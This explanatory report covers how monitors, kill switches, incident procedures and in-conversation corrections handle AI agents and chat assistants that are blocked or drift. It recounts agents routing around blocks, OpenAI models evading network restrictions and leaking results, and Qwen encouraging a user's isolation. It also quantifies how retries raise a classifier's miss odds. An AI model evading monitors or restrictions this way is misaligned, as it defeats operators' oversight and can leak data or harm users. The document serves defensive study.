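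The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without one. Much of the increase comes from running the planner and the verifier on every turn, including turns with no rejection. The extra computation goes mainly to checking every action, so a system that ended the run at a blocked action would also need it until that point.

### How many retries are useful

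Agents that can use an explanation usually do so at once. In Sah's experiment, more than 95% of the 2,414 series of rejections ended after one rejection, when the verifier accepted the agent's next proposal. The verifier rejected three proposals in a row in only 28 runs, giving the same reason each time, and only one of those runs succeeded. When Sah and colleagues recalculated their results as if these runs had ended at the third rejection, the overall success rate hardly changed.

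Sun and colleagues found much the same pattern with larger agents. Of 1,885 "update" decisions, 93.4% led to "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision, and 2.5% reached the limit. Both experiments suggest that a limit of two or three attempts loses little useful work, although an accepted revision may still be wrong.

A limit also matters for safety, because every retry gives the guard another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the guard misses a share *m* of dangerous actions and an agent keeps proposing them. If the guard's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

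1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

Anthropic's classifier for auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions. At that rate, the chance that an overeager action gets through is 17% if the first block ends the run, and 43% if the agent can make three attempts and the classifier's errors are independent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a classifier will often classify similar actions the same way, so the true increase may be smaller. The 43% figure also assumes that the agent keeps trying after a block. If it accepts the first refusal, the chance stays at 17%.

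What happens at the limit varies from system to system:

| System | Limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Sah's TRIAD | Three proposals in a turn | The software carries out the third |
| OSGuard | Three proposals from the same state | The run ends |
| Sun's TRIAD | Three updates at one step | The run ends |
| Auto mode | Three denials in a row or 20 in a session | The user takes over; with no user present, the process ends |

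### Auto mode's approach

In auto mode, Claude receives the denial and its reason instead of the tool call's result. Since the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent would get 20 false denials only after about 5,000 harmless checked calls. An honest agent could still get three denials in a row if it kept retrying an action that the classifier had misjudged.

Besides the miss rate for overeager actions, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the files and destinations it was protecting. None of these rates describes ordinary use, where most dangerous actions are not deliberate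 attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running auto mode in isolated environments.

Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block or asks the user for permission, but it gives no figures for how often either happens. Blocks are common enough for this to matter. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

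An agent looking for another way forward may choose a worse one. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, so the agent reran the command with an option to skip the check. Ordinary errors triggered both attempts, but a monitor's denial could easily have the same effect. The monitor therefore has to check the new action as strictly as the first.

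Some actions remain blocked even if the user asks for them. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can also write fixed rules, which the software applies before the classifier. Neither measure has to end the run, since the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

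### Offering a permitted alternative

Besides the reason an action was blocked, the agent needs to know what it can do next, which is often a step it missed. In one of Sah's airline runs, the agent tried to change a booking before checking the customer's identity. The verifier rejected the change and named the documents that would prove who the customer was. The agent asked for them, checked the customer's identity and then made the change.

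In other cases, the alternative is a narrower version of the same action. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A denial that gave this reason would also indicate the solution, a read-only role.

Sometimes the agent has no permitted way to do what the user wants. In another airline run, a customer demanded a full refund on a basic ticket and claimed to have booked it ten hours earlier. The airline's records showed that more than 24 hours had passed, so the rules did not allow a refund. The verifier blocked the agent, which then explained the rule and offered to transfer the customer to a human. The customer kept insisting, and the agent made the transfer, which the benchmark counted as correct.

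This kind of transfer is an escalation channel, an approved way for an agent to pass on a problem it cannot solve within the rules. Without one, the agent in the refund case could only have repeated its refusal or broken the rule. The channel is useful only if someone answers, and a person who receives many trivial requests may start approving them out of habit, as people do with permission prompts.

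It is hard to tell how much suggesting an alternative adds to giving a good reason. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran ToolSafe's guard inside their own TRIAD system. The four agents completed an average of about 16% of their ASB tasks with that guard and 68.6% with the guard Sun's team had trained to guide revisions. But the two guards also differed in how often they told the agent to refuse, so the gap reflects both better decisions and better guidance. None of these experiments gave the same agent the same refusal with and without a suggested alternative, or tested the same agent with and without an escalation channel.

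### When to explain and when to stop

Returning an explanation is the better default when the agent is trying to do what its user wants and has a permitted way to continue. After a false positive, the agent can retry instead of losing the whole task, and after a correct block, it can still finish the legitimate part of its work. ToolSafe's results suggest that feedback can also help an agent that has started to follow planted instructions, though mainly by stopping the attack. Most attacks that would have succeeded without a guard failed, but the share of completed user tasks rose by only about seven points. The tests used fixed attack texts, and an attacker who adapted to the refusals might do better.

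An explanation is more likely to do harm when the agent is deliberately working against the user, because it reveals what the monitor blocks and gives the agent another attempt. It is often unclear at the first block whether an agent is cooperative, but its next action provides some evidence, depending on whether it uses the explanation to switch to a permitted route or tries to reach the same forbidden result by other means.

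In the running example, the refusal of the database command could read: "The request to fix a failing test does not cover connecting to the production database. You can set up a local test database or ask the developer how to continue." If the agent starts a local database, the run continues and the block has barely disrupted the work. If it puts the production password into a script instead, the monitor should block the script too and count it as a second attempt at the same thing. After a third attempt, the software should pause the run and call the developer, even if the agent has a plausible reason for each attempt.

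## When should a session be reset, isolated or stopped?

When an agent keeps trying to reach a forbidden result, the software pauses the run and someone has to decide whether to reset, isolate or stop the session. A reset suits an agent that is confused but has done no harm, because it removes the confusing context and lets the work restart. Isolation is better when people need to investigate and the session could still do damage. A stop is necessary when even one more action could cause unacceptable harm. None of these measures undoes what the agent has already done, so each works best within a procedure that also revokes access, saves the evidence and reverses the changes.

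### What each measure leaves behind

A session leaves traces in many places besides its context:

| Trace of the session | After a reset | After isolation | After a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Gone, unless the software saved a copy | Still there to inspect | Survives only if the software saved it |
| Changed files | Unchanged by the reset | Out of reach of other systems | As they were, perhaps half finished |
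| Saved memory | The next session may read it | Still there, cut off from other sessions | The next session may read it |
| Sent messages | With their recipients | With their recipients | With their recipients |
| Credentials | Still valid | Useless to this session, valid elsewhere | Valid until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Programs the agent started | May still be running | May be running without a network | May still be running |

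When resetting a session, it is easy to overlook the notes that many agents save to a file and read at the start of later sessions. If the coding agent in the running example has noted where to find the production password, a fresh agent will read the note and know where to find it too. A planted instruction can survive a reset in the same way. Whoever resets the session should therefore also set aside any notes the old agent wrote until someone has checked them.

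Resetting, isolating or stopping a session cannot retrieve information that has already left it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it got past the restrictions on its network access and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record submissions cited it. The leaked information was a useful training technique, so it did little harm, but a leaked password could have spread just as fast.

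### Why a clean context can help

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier mistakes cause new ones. They gave models a simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total over many turns, and controlled how many of the earlier answers in the context were wrong. The more errors the context contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Larger models still showed this effect, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not.

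In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received everything at once. The models tended to guess missing details early and then build on their guesses. When the researchers put the same pieces into one message in a new conversation, performance returned to about 95% of its original level.

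They also tried repeating all the pieces at the end of the old conversation, which resembles a corrective message. GPT-4o scored about 59% in the ordinary long conversation, 77% with the repetition and 91% in a new conversation. The model had the same instructions in the last two cases, so the 14-point difference probably comes from keeping the old conversation in the context. This is the most direct evidence that a reset can do more than a reminder.

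The case is less clear for newer models. GPT-4o is old, and Sinha's result suggests that reasoning protects against at least one kind of contamination, though it doesn't seem to protect against every kind. In Menon's trading simulation, several newer models continued in the wrong direction after taking over a run that had already drifted. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and had to train the long-running model specifically to remember them better.

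A reset helps only if the cause of the problem is in the context. It also discards the session's useful discoveries, so it loses much more after five hundred steps than after five.

### What to carry into the new session

A fresh agent with no record of the earlier attempt may repeat its work and its mistakes. The simplest remedy is to ask the old agent for a summary, but it would write that summary from the context the reset is meant to remove. If the old agent has wrongly concluded that the build settings are causing a test to fail, it will probably state this as a fact. The new agent is then less likely to notice the mistake, because it has the conclusion without the test output that contradicts it. The summary could also include a planted instruction, reworded as something the user wants.

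Laban's restarts avoided this problem because the new conversations contained only the user's information and none of the model's earlier answers. A monitor can do much the same without relying on the old agent's account. Ordinary software can copy the user's messages word for word, list the changed files from version control, attach the latest test results and add the monitor's record of blocked actions.

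The old agent's other findings are worth keeping only if someone can check them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording agent runs, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Each claim in a summary should therefore point to a file or a tool result. The reviewer should remove any claim without such support, and anything phrased as an instruction unless it comes from the user.

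In Zhao and colleagues' AgentTether experiment, the agent's own reflection on a failed run helped hardly more than a plain retry, while an outside diagnosis helped considerably. The difference may be smaller when the agent has a clear error message to reflect on, but the result favours a summary that the failed agent didn't write.

For the running example, the new session could start with this note: "The user asked for a fix to one failing test. According to its log, the test could not connect to a database. The previous session changed the logging helper and the build settings, and both are now back to their earlier versions. There is no test database yet. The task does not include access to the production database." The developer can check every line in a minute or two.

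### How quickly a stop takes effect

A reset can wait until someone has prepared such a note, but a stop usually can't. In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the company's monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

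In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. A job that uses a model as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
2. The job attaches this number to every request for output from a model.
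3. Before answering, the servers that run the model check with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. When a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the servers refuse its further requests.

OpenAI put the check in the servers because researchers often change the code of their jobs, which makes that code a poor place for an important safeguard. The servers run fewer, more uniform programs. A company that rents its models can't change the servers, but it could get a similar effect by sending all its agents' requests through its own gateway.

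The stop takes at most 35 seconds, because the system stores permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, so they do not include the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. The full calculation is

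actions before the halt = actions per second × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 actions while Control Room stops it. Human delays are far longer. Under a rule that OpenAI described in August 2026, teams should pause a flagged activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

| Delay | Length | Actions at one per second |
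|---|---|---|
| Control Room, at most | 35 seconds | 35 |
| Time allowed to rule out a false positive | 30 minutes | 1,800 |
| Manual stop in September, after the alert | About 2.5 hours | About 9,000 |

Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would therefore make little difference if the decision still took half an hour. The 30-minute rule does have a sensible default, which is to pause the activity when the team is unsure. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would be faster, but false positives would then cause more interruptions.

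A single agent usually needs more than a second per action, but a job may run many agents at once. A hundred agents, each acting once per second, would take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds. The number of actions is only a rough guide to the damage, because one command can delete thousands of files.

Control Room cuts off the model, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own code keeps running. A script the agent has already started could presumably continue too, although the agent can no longer write a new one. An operator who wants to end all activity has to shut down those programs separately.

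If Control Room fails, the servers refuse every request. This prevents anyone from escaping control by disabling the system, but an outage also halts jobs in which nothing has gone wrong. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the rule applied at launch only to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

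There is little public evidence on how well Control Room works. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not released independent test results, the number of jobs Control Room has stopped or the number of those stops that were false alarms. The monitoring that triggers a stop also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the model output it monitors.

### A stopping procedure

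In October 2026, the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices to follow before and after a stop. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The guide calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order directed US agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

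The guide covers incidents where an agent breaks its operator's rules without anyone instructing it to. It excludes actions caused primarily by prompt injection, because in those cases the agent is following an attacker's instructions. The distinction matters for deciding whether the model itself needs attention, but the first few minutes of the incident response are much the same in either case.

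The guide recommends building mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent to halt new actions. It also recommends writing a policy in advance that assigns a response to each defined scenario. A clear policy like this might have prevented the confusion among OpenAI's reviewers in September. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the policy should cover failures of the monitor and attempts to tamper with it.

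Stopping a session should include revoking its access, because halting the model does not disable a password that it has copied into a script. If each session has its own short-lived credentials, the operator can cancel them without affecting anyone else, whereas cancelling a developer's login that the agent is using also locks out the developer. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the NIST guide for leaving identities and access tokens out of its monitoring practices and calls for credentials that operators can revoke. Parnes writes from the viewpoint of a security vendor, and the guide does include credential management among its preparations, but revocation is still easy to forget.

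**The record must be saved before any repairs**, because restoring a file can overwrite evidence of what happened to it. For a coding agent, the record includes the context, the tool calls and their results, the changed files and the versions of the model and monitor. According to The Vanguard USA, the guide also recommends keeping the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its environment as far as an investigation requires. The agent should not be able to access the saved copy. Few of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed were reported to keep records that would reveal tampering.

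**Reversible damage should be undone.** In the running example, this means reverting the stray edits and, if a backup exists, restoring the database. For messages that have already gone out, the practical remedy is to tell the recipients. The guide has a separate practice on working with affected parties.

A restarted session should have less access than the old one until someone understands what caused the problem. If the cause is already clear and harmless, such as a missing test database, fixing it and withholding the production password is enough.

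These steps can overlap. Microsoft recommends staged remediation to reduce active harm within the first hour. For example, an operator can cancel a password immediately and spend the next day working out how the agent found it.

### Halting in a safe state

Stopping an agent or isolating a system can itself cause damage. Amazon Web Services (2026) warns, in slides published by NIST, that customers often improvise containment during an incident. Killing an agent can then corrupt data that other systems rely on, and isolating a data store can take down a live service. In the worst cases, the response does more damage than the attacker. Amazon attributes this to customers not having worked out beforehand which business functions depended on which technical components.

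One solution is to design the work so that it can stop safely. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the software stops the agent partway through a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. For tasks without this protection, the developer can define safe stopping points, such as after each customer's record in a long update. The software could let a harmless action run to the next such point, but it should interrupt a dangerous one immediately.

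The EU AI Act will require a way to safely halt high-risk AI systems, which include some used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing the system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". This applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act does not set a maximum time for the halt.

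The requirement does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall into neither category, but a safe halt is just as useful there.

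### Automating the response

People are too slow to carry out the whole procedure for every small incident. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system that makes the agent handle much of it. A developer writes rules in plain language, each with a tool that triggers a check, a description of the incident and instructions for the repair. Under one rule, an agent that has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there.

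After each tool call that matches a rule, the agent checks its environment to decide whether the incident has occurred. If it has, the agent carries out the repair, ends the original task, and then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

The researchers ran AIR on benchmark tasks designed to lead to harm, with GPT-5 as the agent. They checked by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

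| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective rule against a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 (95.6%) | All 122 that counted as repairable | 535 (94.4%) |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (93.7%) | 138 (96.5%) |
| Computer use | 47 | 44 (93.6%) | 43 (91.5%) | 43 (91.5%) |

The coding agent's perfect repair record covers only about a fifth of its incidents. The other 445 came from categories that the researchers classed as irreversible. Some clearly were irreversible, such as reading a sensitive file or posting one online. Others involved writing faulty code, which someone could presumably correct before using it. Still, automatic repair came too late to help with many of the incidents, and AIR could only try to prevent future ones.

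When the agents had to work out their own response instead of following specific repair instructions, the share of successful repairs fell from 92.3% to 81.0% for the robot and from 97.7% to 76.6% for the computer-use agent. (The 97.7% counts only the incidents that AIR detected.) Without the instructions, the agents also took about 30% longer. This supports the US guide's advice to decide on responses before an incident.

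The new rules also prevented most repeats. In a sample of 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third. For the robot, they fell from 67 to five and then two. However, each round used the same tasks, so the experiment shows that AIR can prevent incidents that have already occurred from recurring, but is weaker evidence that it can prevent unfamiliar ones.

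AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless robot tasks or 35 harmless browser tasks. Zero errors in 50 tasks is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The browser agent completed only eight of its tasks, so AIR had few chances to interrupt successful work there. The test covered incident detection and did not establish how often the new rules would block a legitimate plan.

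Detection and repair together took about 17 seconds for the coding agent, 31 for the robot and 38 for the computer-use agent. The checks also made harmless robot and browser tasks take 40% to 44% longer. Smaller models running in parallel could reduce this delay, but the researchers only proposed that.

The rules were written by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk, which probably made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, the detection rate ranged from 84.6% for the coding agent to 96.0% for the robot. Some of GPT-5's rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

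AIR's greatest weakness in handling serious incidents is that the agent that caused the problem also judges and repairs it. That is reasonable after an honest mistake. But an agent following planted instructions might decide that nothing is wrong, and one with a contaminated context might make the damage worse. An automatic repair can also destroy evidence. In one of AIR's example rules, the agent deletes a phishing email that an investigator would want to read. For a serious incident, it would be safer to halt the agent, save the record and give the repair instructions to a fresh session, but the AIR paper did not test this arrangement.

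### Restarting with limits

OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after the model repeatedly evaded restrictions. Before restarting it, the company turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions over longer runs, and built a monitor that evaluates the whole run rather than each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the session continue if the alarm was false.

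OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI published no catch rate and the replays could not reproduce every situation exactly. The company judged all the misses to be of low severity, but one was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to end on that machine if the command had not timed out.

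OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. The first safeguards were deliberately cautious, and the company has since adjusted them to interrupt less often. After the September incident, it chose a simpler limit. According to The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

According to The Vanguard USA's summary, the US guide recommends that before any restart, operators confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. They should test the shutdown mechanisms by stopping a harmless run, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September when the company needed it.

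A sensible restart for the coding agent would use a separate copy of the project, a local test database and a new session without the production password. The developer could restore wider access after the test passes and someone has reviewed the changes. If the new agent also starts looking for production data, the task or the project is probably the cause, so another reset is unlikely to help.

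## How can a chat assistant that drifts out of character be brought back?

A developer can restart a coding agent from a short note, but restarting a personal conversation loses much of what the user came for, so it is worth trying to correct a chat assistant while the conversation continues. A company can add a reminder to the context, delete and rewrite unsafe text as the model produces it, or adjust the model's internal calculations. In separate experiments, rewriting cut harmful replies by more than half, and adjusting the calculations cut them by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores. Both experiments used open models much less capable than the leading ones, and most of the requests were harmful from the start. Reminders are in everyday use, but nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether they restore an assistant's character in an emotional conversation.

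### How an assistant drifts

A language model learns from text by all sorts of people, so it can continue a conversation in many voices. Further training makes it answer by default as one character, a helpful assistant. Researchers call it "persona drift" when the model drifts away from that character.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this drift in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Other AI models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed close to their usual character when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness, even though these users were not trying to trick them.

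The messages that led to drift could be ordinary. In one, a user described how their hands had shaken at a pottery class. In others, users asked for writing in a particular voice or complained that the assistant was hedging.

Each reply can also look harmless by itself. In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a trauma they were afraid to share with anyone else, and Qwen promised always to listen without judgement. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen supported each step. When the user announced that they would never talk to anyone else again, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". A monitor that reads one message at a time would have had little to flag until late in the conversation.

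Real conversations of this kind also tend to be long. In chat logs that Stanford SPIRALS analysed, conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Conversations in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient also tended to be longer. These are correlations, and a user's attachment could explain both the messages and the length.

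The assistant seems to drift because the user's messages do, not from the conversation's length alone. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Because the model mostly follows the current message, it can also recover quickly. In another test, Qwen had taken on the role of a criminal information broker and consistently answered harmful requests. A series of practical how-to questions brought it back to its usual range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the replays.

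### Reminders in the context

The simplest correction is to repeat the model's instructions. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, which includes the instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026, lists six reminders and warnings that the company may send Claude when a classifier flags a message or some other condition is met. One of them, the long-conversation reminder, is meant to help Claude remember its instructions, and Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message. Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, keeps the same rule.

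The end of the latest message is probably a good place for a reminder, because that message strongly influences the reply. But users can type there too, and some might pass off their own text as Anthropic's. The prompts therefore tell Claude to be cautious about such text and that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions. A forged reminder to be more cautious could still work, but it would do less damage than one to be less cautious.

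The published prompts do not include the reminder's wording or the conversation length at which it appears. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes further instructions missing from the published text, although he learned of them by asking the model.

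Some users have seen the reminders anyway, in the reasoning Claude displays before it answers. *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, says the reminders told Claude to stop calling the user's ideas valuable, to look for flaws in them and to watch for symptoms of mental illness. The essay compares seeing the reminders to overhearing a restaurant manager tell the waiter to stop being friendly because a customer has stayed too long. On the author's site, feelthebern quotes a user whose long conversations all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were.

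These complaints come from people who chose to write about the problem, so they don't show how common it is. But they are plausible, because a reminder triggered by conversation length would reach both someone losing touch with reality and a novelist working on chapter twelve, for whom it would be a false positive.

Several rules in the newer prompts would address the complaints if Claude followed them. The Opus 5 prompt tells Claude not to treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality, and to raise concerns kindly without "recounting or auditing the conversation". Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells it not to make claims about a user's mental state or name a diagnosis the user hasn't mentioned. Anthropic has not published figures showing whether these rules reduced unwarranted suspicion.

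Reminders do not cause every unwelcome remark about a user's wellbeing. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had been telling people to go to sleep, which an Anthropic employee called a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models.

### What controlled studies say about reminders

In the closest experiment, Dongre and colleagues tested goal reminders. Averaged over whole conversations, reminders reduced divergence from the reference model by 7.5% for the smaller Llama model, 6.5% for Qwen2-7B and 11.8% for the larger Llama model. These gains are modest, but the study also estimated that the level at which the larger Llama model's divergence would settle was slightly higher with reminders, at 15.7 rather than 14.8.

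Reminders may do better when the instruction is easy to check. The same researchers asked models to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while a user pushed for a chattier style. In their published example, with a limit of 130 words, the smaller Llama model wrote 170 words on the second turn and 160 on the third, then 125 after a reminder. A single example proves little, and a word limit is much simpler than a character, which requires the model to judge whether it is being warm or encouraging someone's isolation.

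Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, but the company reports that updates to the system prompt largely dealt with such problems. This suggests that instructions in the context can change behaviour in emotional conversations. The evidence for reminders is indirect, however, because a system prompt is there from the first message, while a reminder has to counteract everything that came before it.

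### Rewriting a reply before the user reads it

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a system that catches unsafe text while the model is still writing. In their main experiments it worked like this:

1. The software holds back the newest 40 tokens, roughly 30 words, while the user reads what came before.
2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the user's question and the whole reply so far and classifies the reply as safe or unsafe.
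3. If it is unsafe, the software deletes the held-back text and returns the model to the state it was in before writing it.
4. The software shows the model its draft and asks it for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized".
5. The self-criticism takes the place of the deleted text, and the model continues from there. The guard can trigger up to five corrections, after which the loop ends even if the text is still unsafe.

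The researchers tested CARE with Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a set of safety test questions. Without correction, about 12.3% of the replies were harmful. The table compares different ways of handling the gap left after the software deleted unsafe text. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the reply over one by GPT-4o.

| After deleting unsafe text | Harmful replies | Quality score |
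|---|---|---|
| Let the model try again | 10.1% | 58.3 |
| Start the new text with the apology | 6.1% | 55.2 |
| Ask for self-criticism, with no set opening | 5.8% | 54.7 |
| Ask for self-criticism that opens with the apology | 4.5% | 56.0 |

Self-criticism with the apology more than halved the harmful replies compared with a plain retry, but the quality score fell by 2.4 points. That score is hard to interpret because a 7-billion-parameter model would not normally beat GPT-4o more than half the time. The judge may have rewarded the model for answering questions that GPT-4o declined.

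This need not conflict with the finding of Huang and colleagues that models struggle to correct their own reasoning, because in CARE the guard has already found the fault for the model. The apology alone produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement over a plain retry, so much of the benefit may come from forcing the sentence to change direction, with little reflection involved.

Correcting only flagged text also preserved far more quality than correcting everything. Hu and colleagues tried an older method that steers each word away from what an unsafe model would choose. Applying it to every reply at full strength reduced harmful replies to 6.6%, but the quality score fell to almost zero. When they applied it only after a flag, harmful replies fell to 4.6% and the quality score was 49.6.

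Holding back more text in a longer buffer gives CARE's guard more to judge and lets the software delete more of a bad passage. With longer buffers, the harmful share fell to about 1%, but users waited for about 120 tokens on average, compared with 57 in the main test, and quality declined further.

CARE has not been tested on persona drift, and its guard might miss most of it. A reply such as "I will be with you forever" is not dangerous in itself, so a guard would have to read the whole conversation and detect that the user was cutting off everyone else.

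### Limiting drift inside the model

Lu and colleagues' own correction uses the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on recognising harmful text. Activations are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token, and they carry the information it uses to choose the next one. The researchers recorded each model's activations as it answered a fixed set of questions, both while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and as the ordinary assistant. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the assistant, which gave a direction in the activations that they named the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

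A model's position on the axis is related to its behaviour as well as its style. Models that were given a role and then asked a harmful question tended to give more harmful answers the further they had moved from the assistant (the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52). Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. But distance does not fully predict harm. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

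Activation capping sets a minimum position on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis (scaled to length one), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along the axis, and *τ* is the limit. If the limit is 10, an activation at 12 is above it, so the formula changes nothing. An activation at 7 is three units short, so the formula adds three units in the direction of the assistant and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

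The method worked best with a limit close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies. If ordinary activations are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the limit and get a small push, so the cap regularly adjusts ordinary replies as well as ones that drift.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. The best settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, which cover following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results on new prompts would probably be a little worse. Between 65% and 89% of the prompts drew harmful replies from the uncapped models, so after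 a 60% reduction, roughly a quarter to a third would still do so.

There is much less evidence on emotional conversations. The researchers replayed a few with the cap switched on and the user's messages unchanged. Qwen no longer encouraged a user's belief that they had discovered a conscious AI, and it suggested that a user who was withdrawing from everyone contact other people. Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap on it recognised signs of serious distress. These improvements are large, but the cases were selected and the users were simulated. A real user would also have reacted to the different replies, perhaps by pushing harder.

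*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026) reports that limits set in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal position in some language lies below the English limit, the cap will act on most ordinary replies in that language. If it lies far above, the model can drift a long way before the cap acts. A company would therefore have to calibrate the cap for every language it serves. Lu and colleagues also did not test the largest commercial models or models trained to reason before answering.

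### Comparing the three corrections

| | Reminder | CARE | Activation capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model ignore it? | Yes | It can't keep the deleted text, but it can repeat the mistake | No, though it can still write something harmful |
| Can the user see it? | Sometimes, in displayed reasoning | Not the deleted text, but probably the apology | No |
| Cost in role-play and grief | Complaints, but no measurements | Not measured | Not measured |
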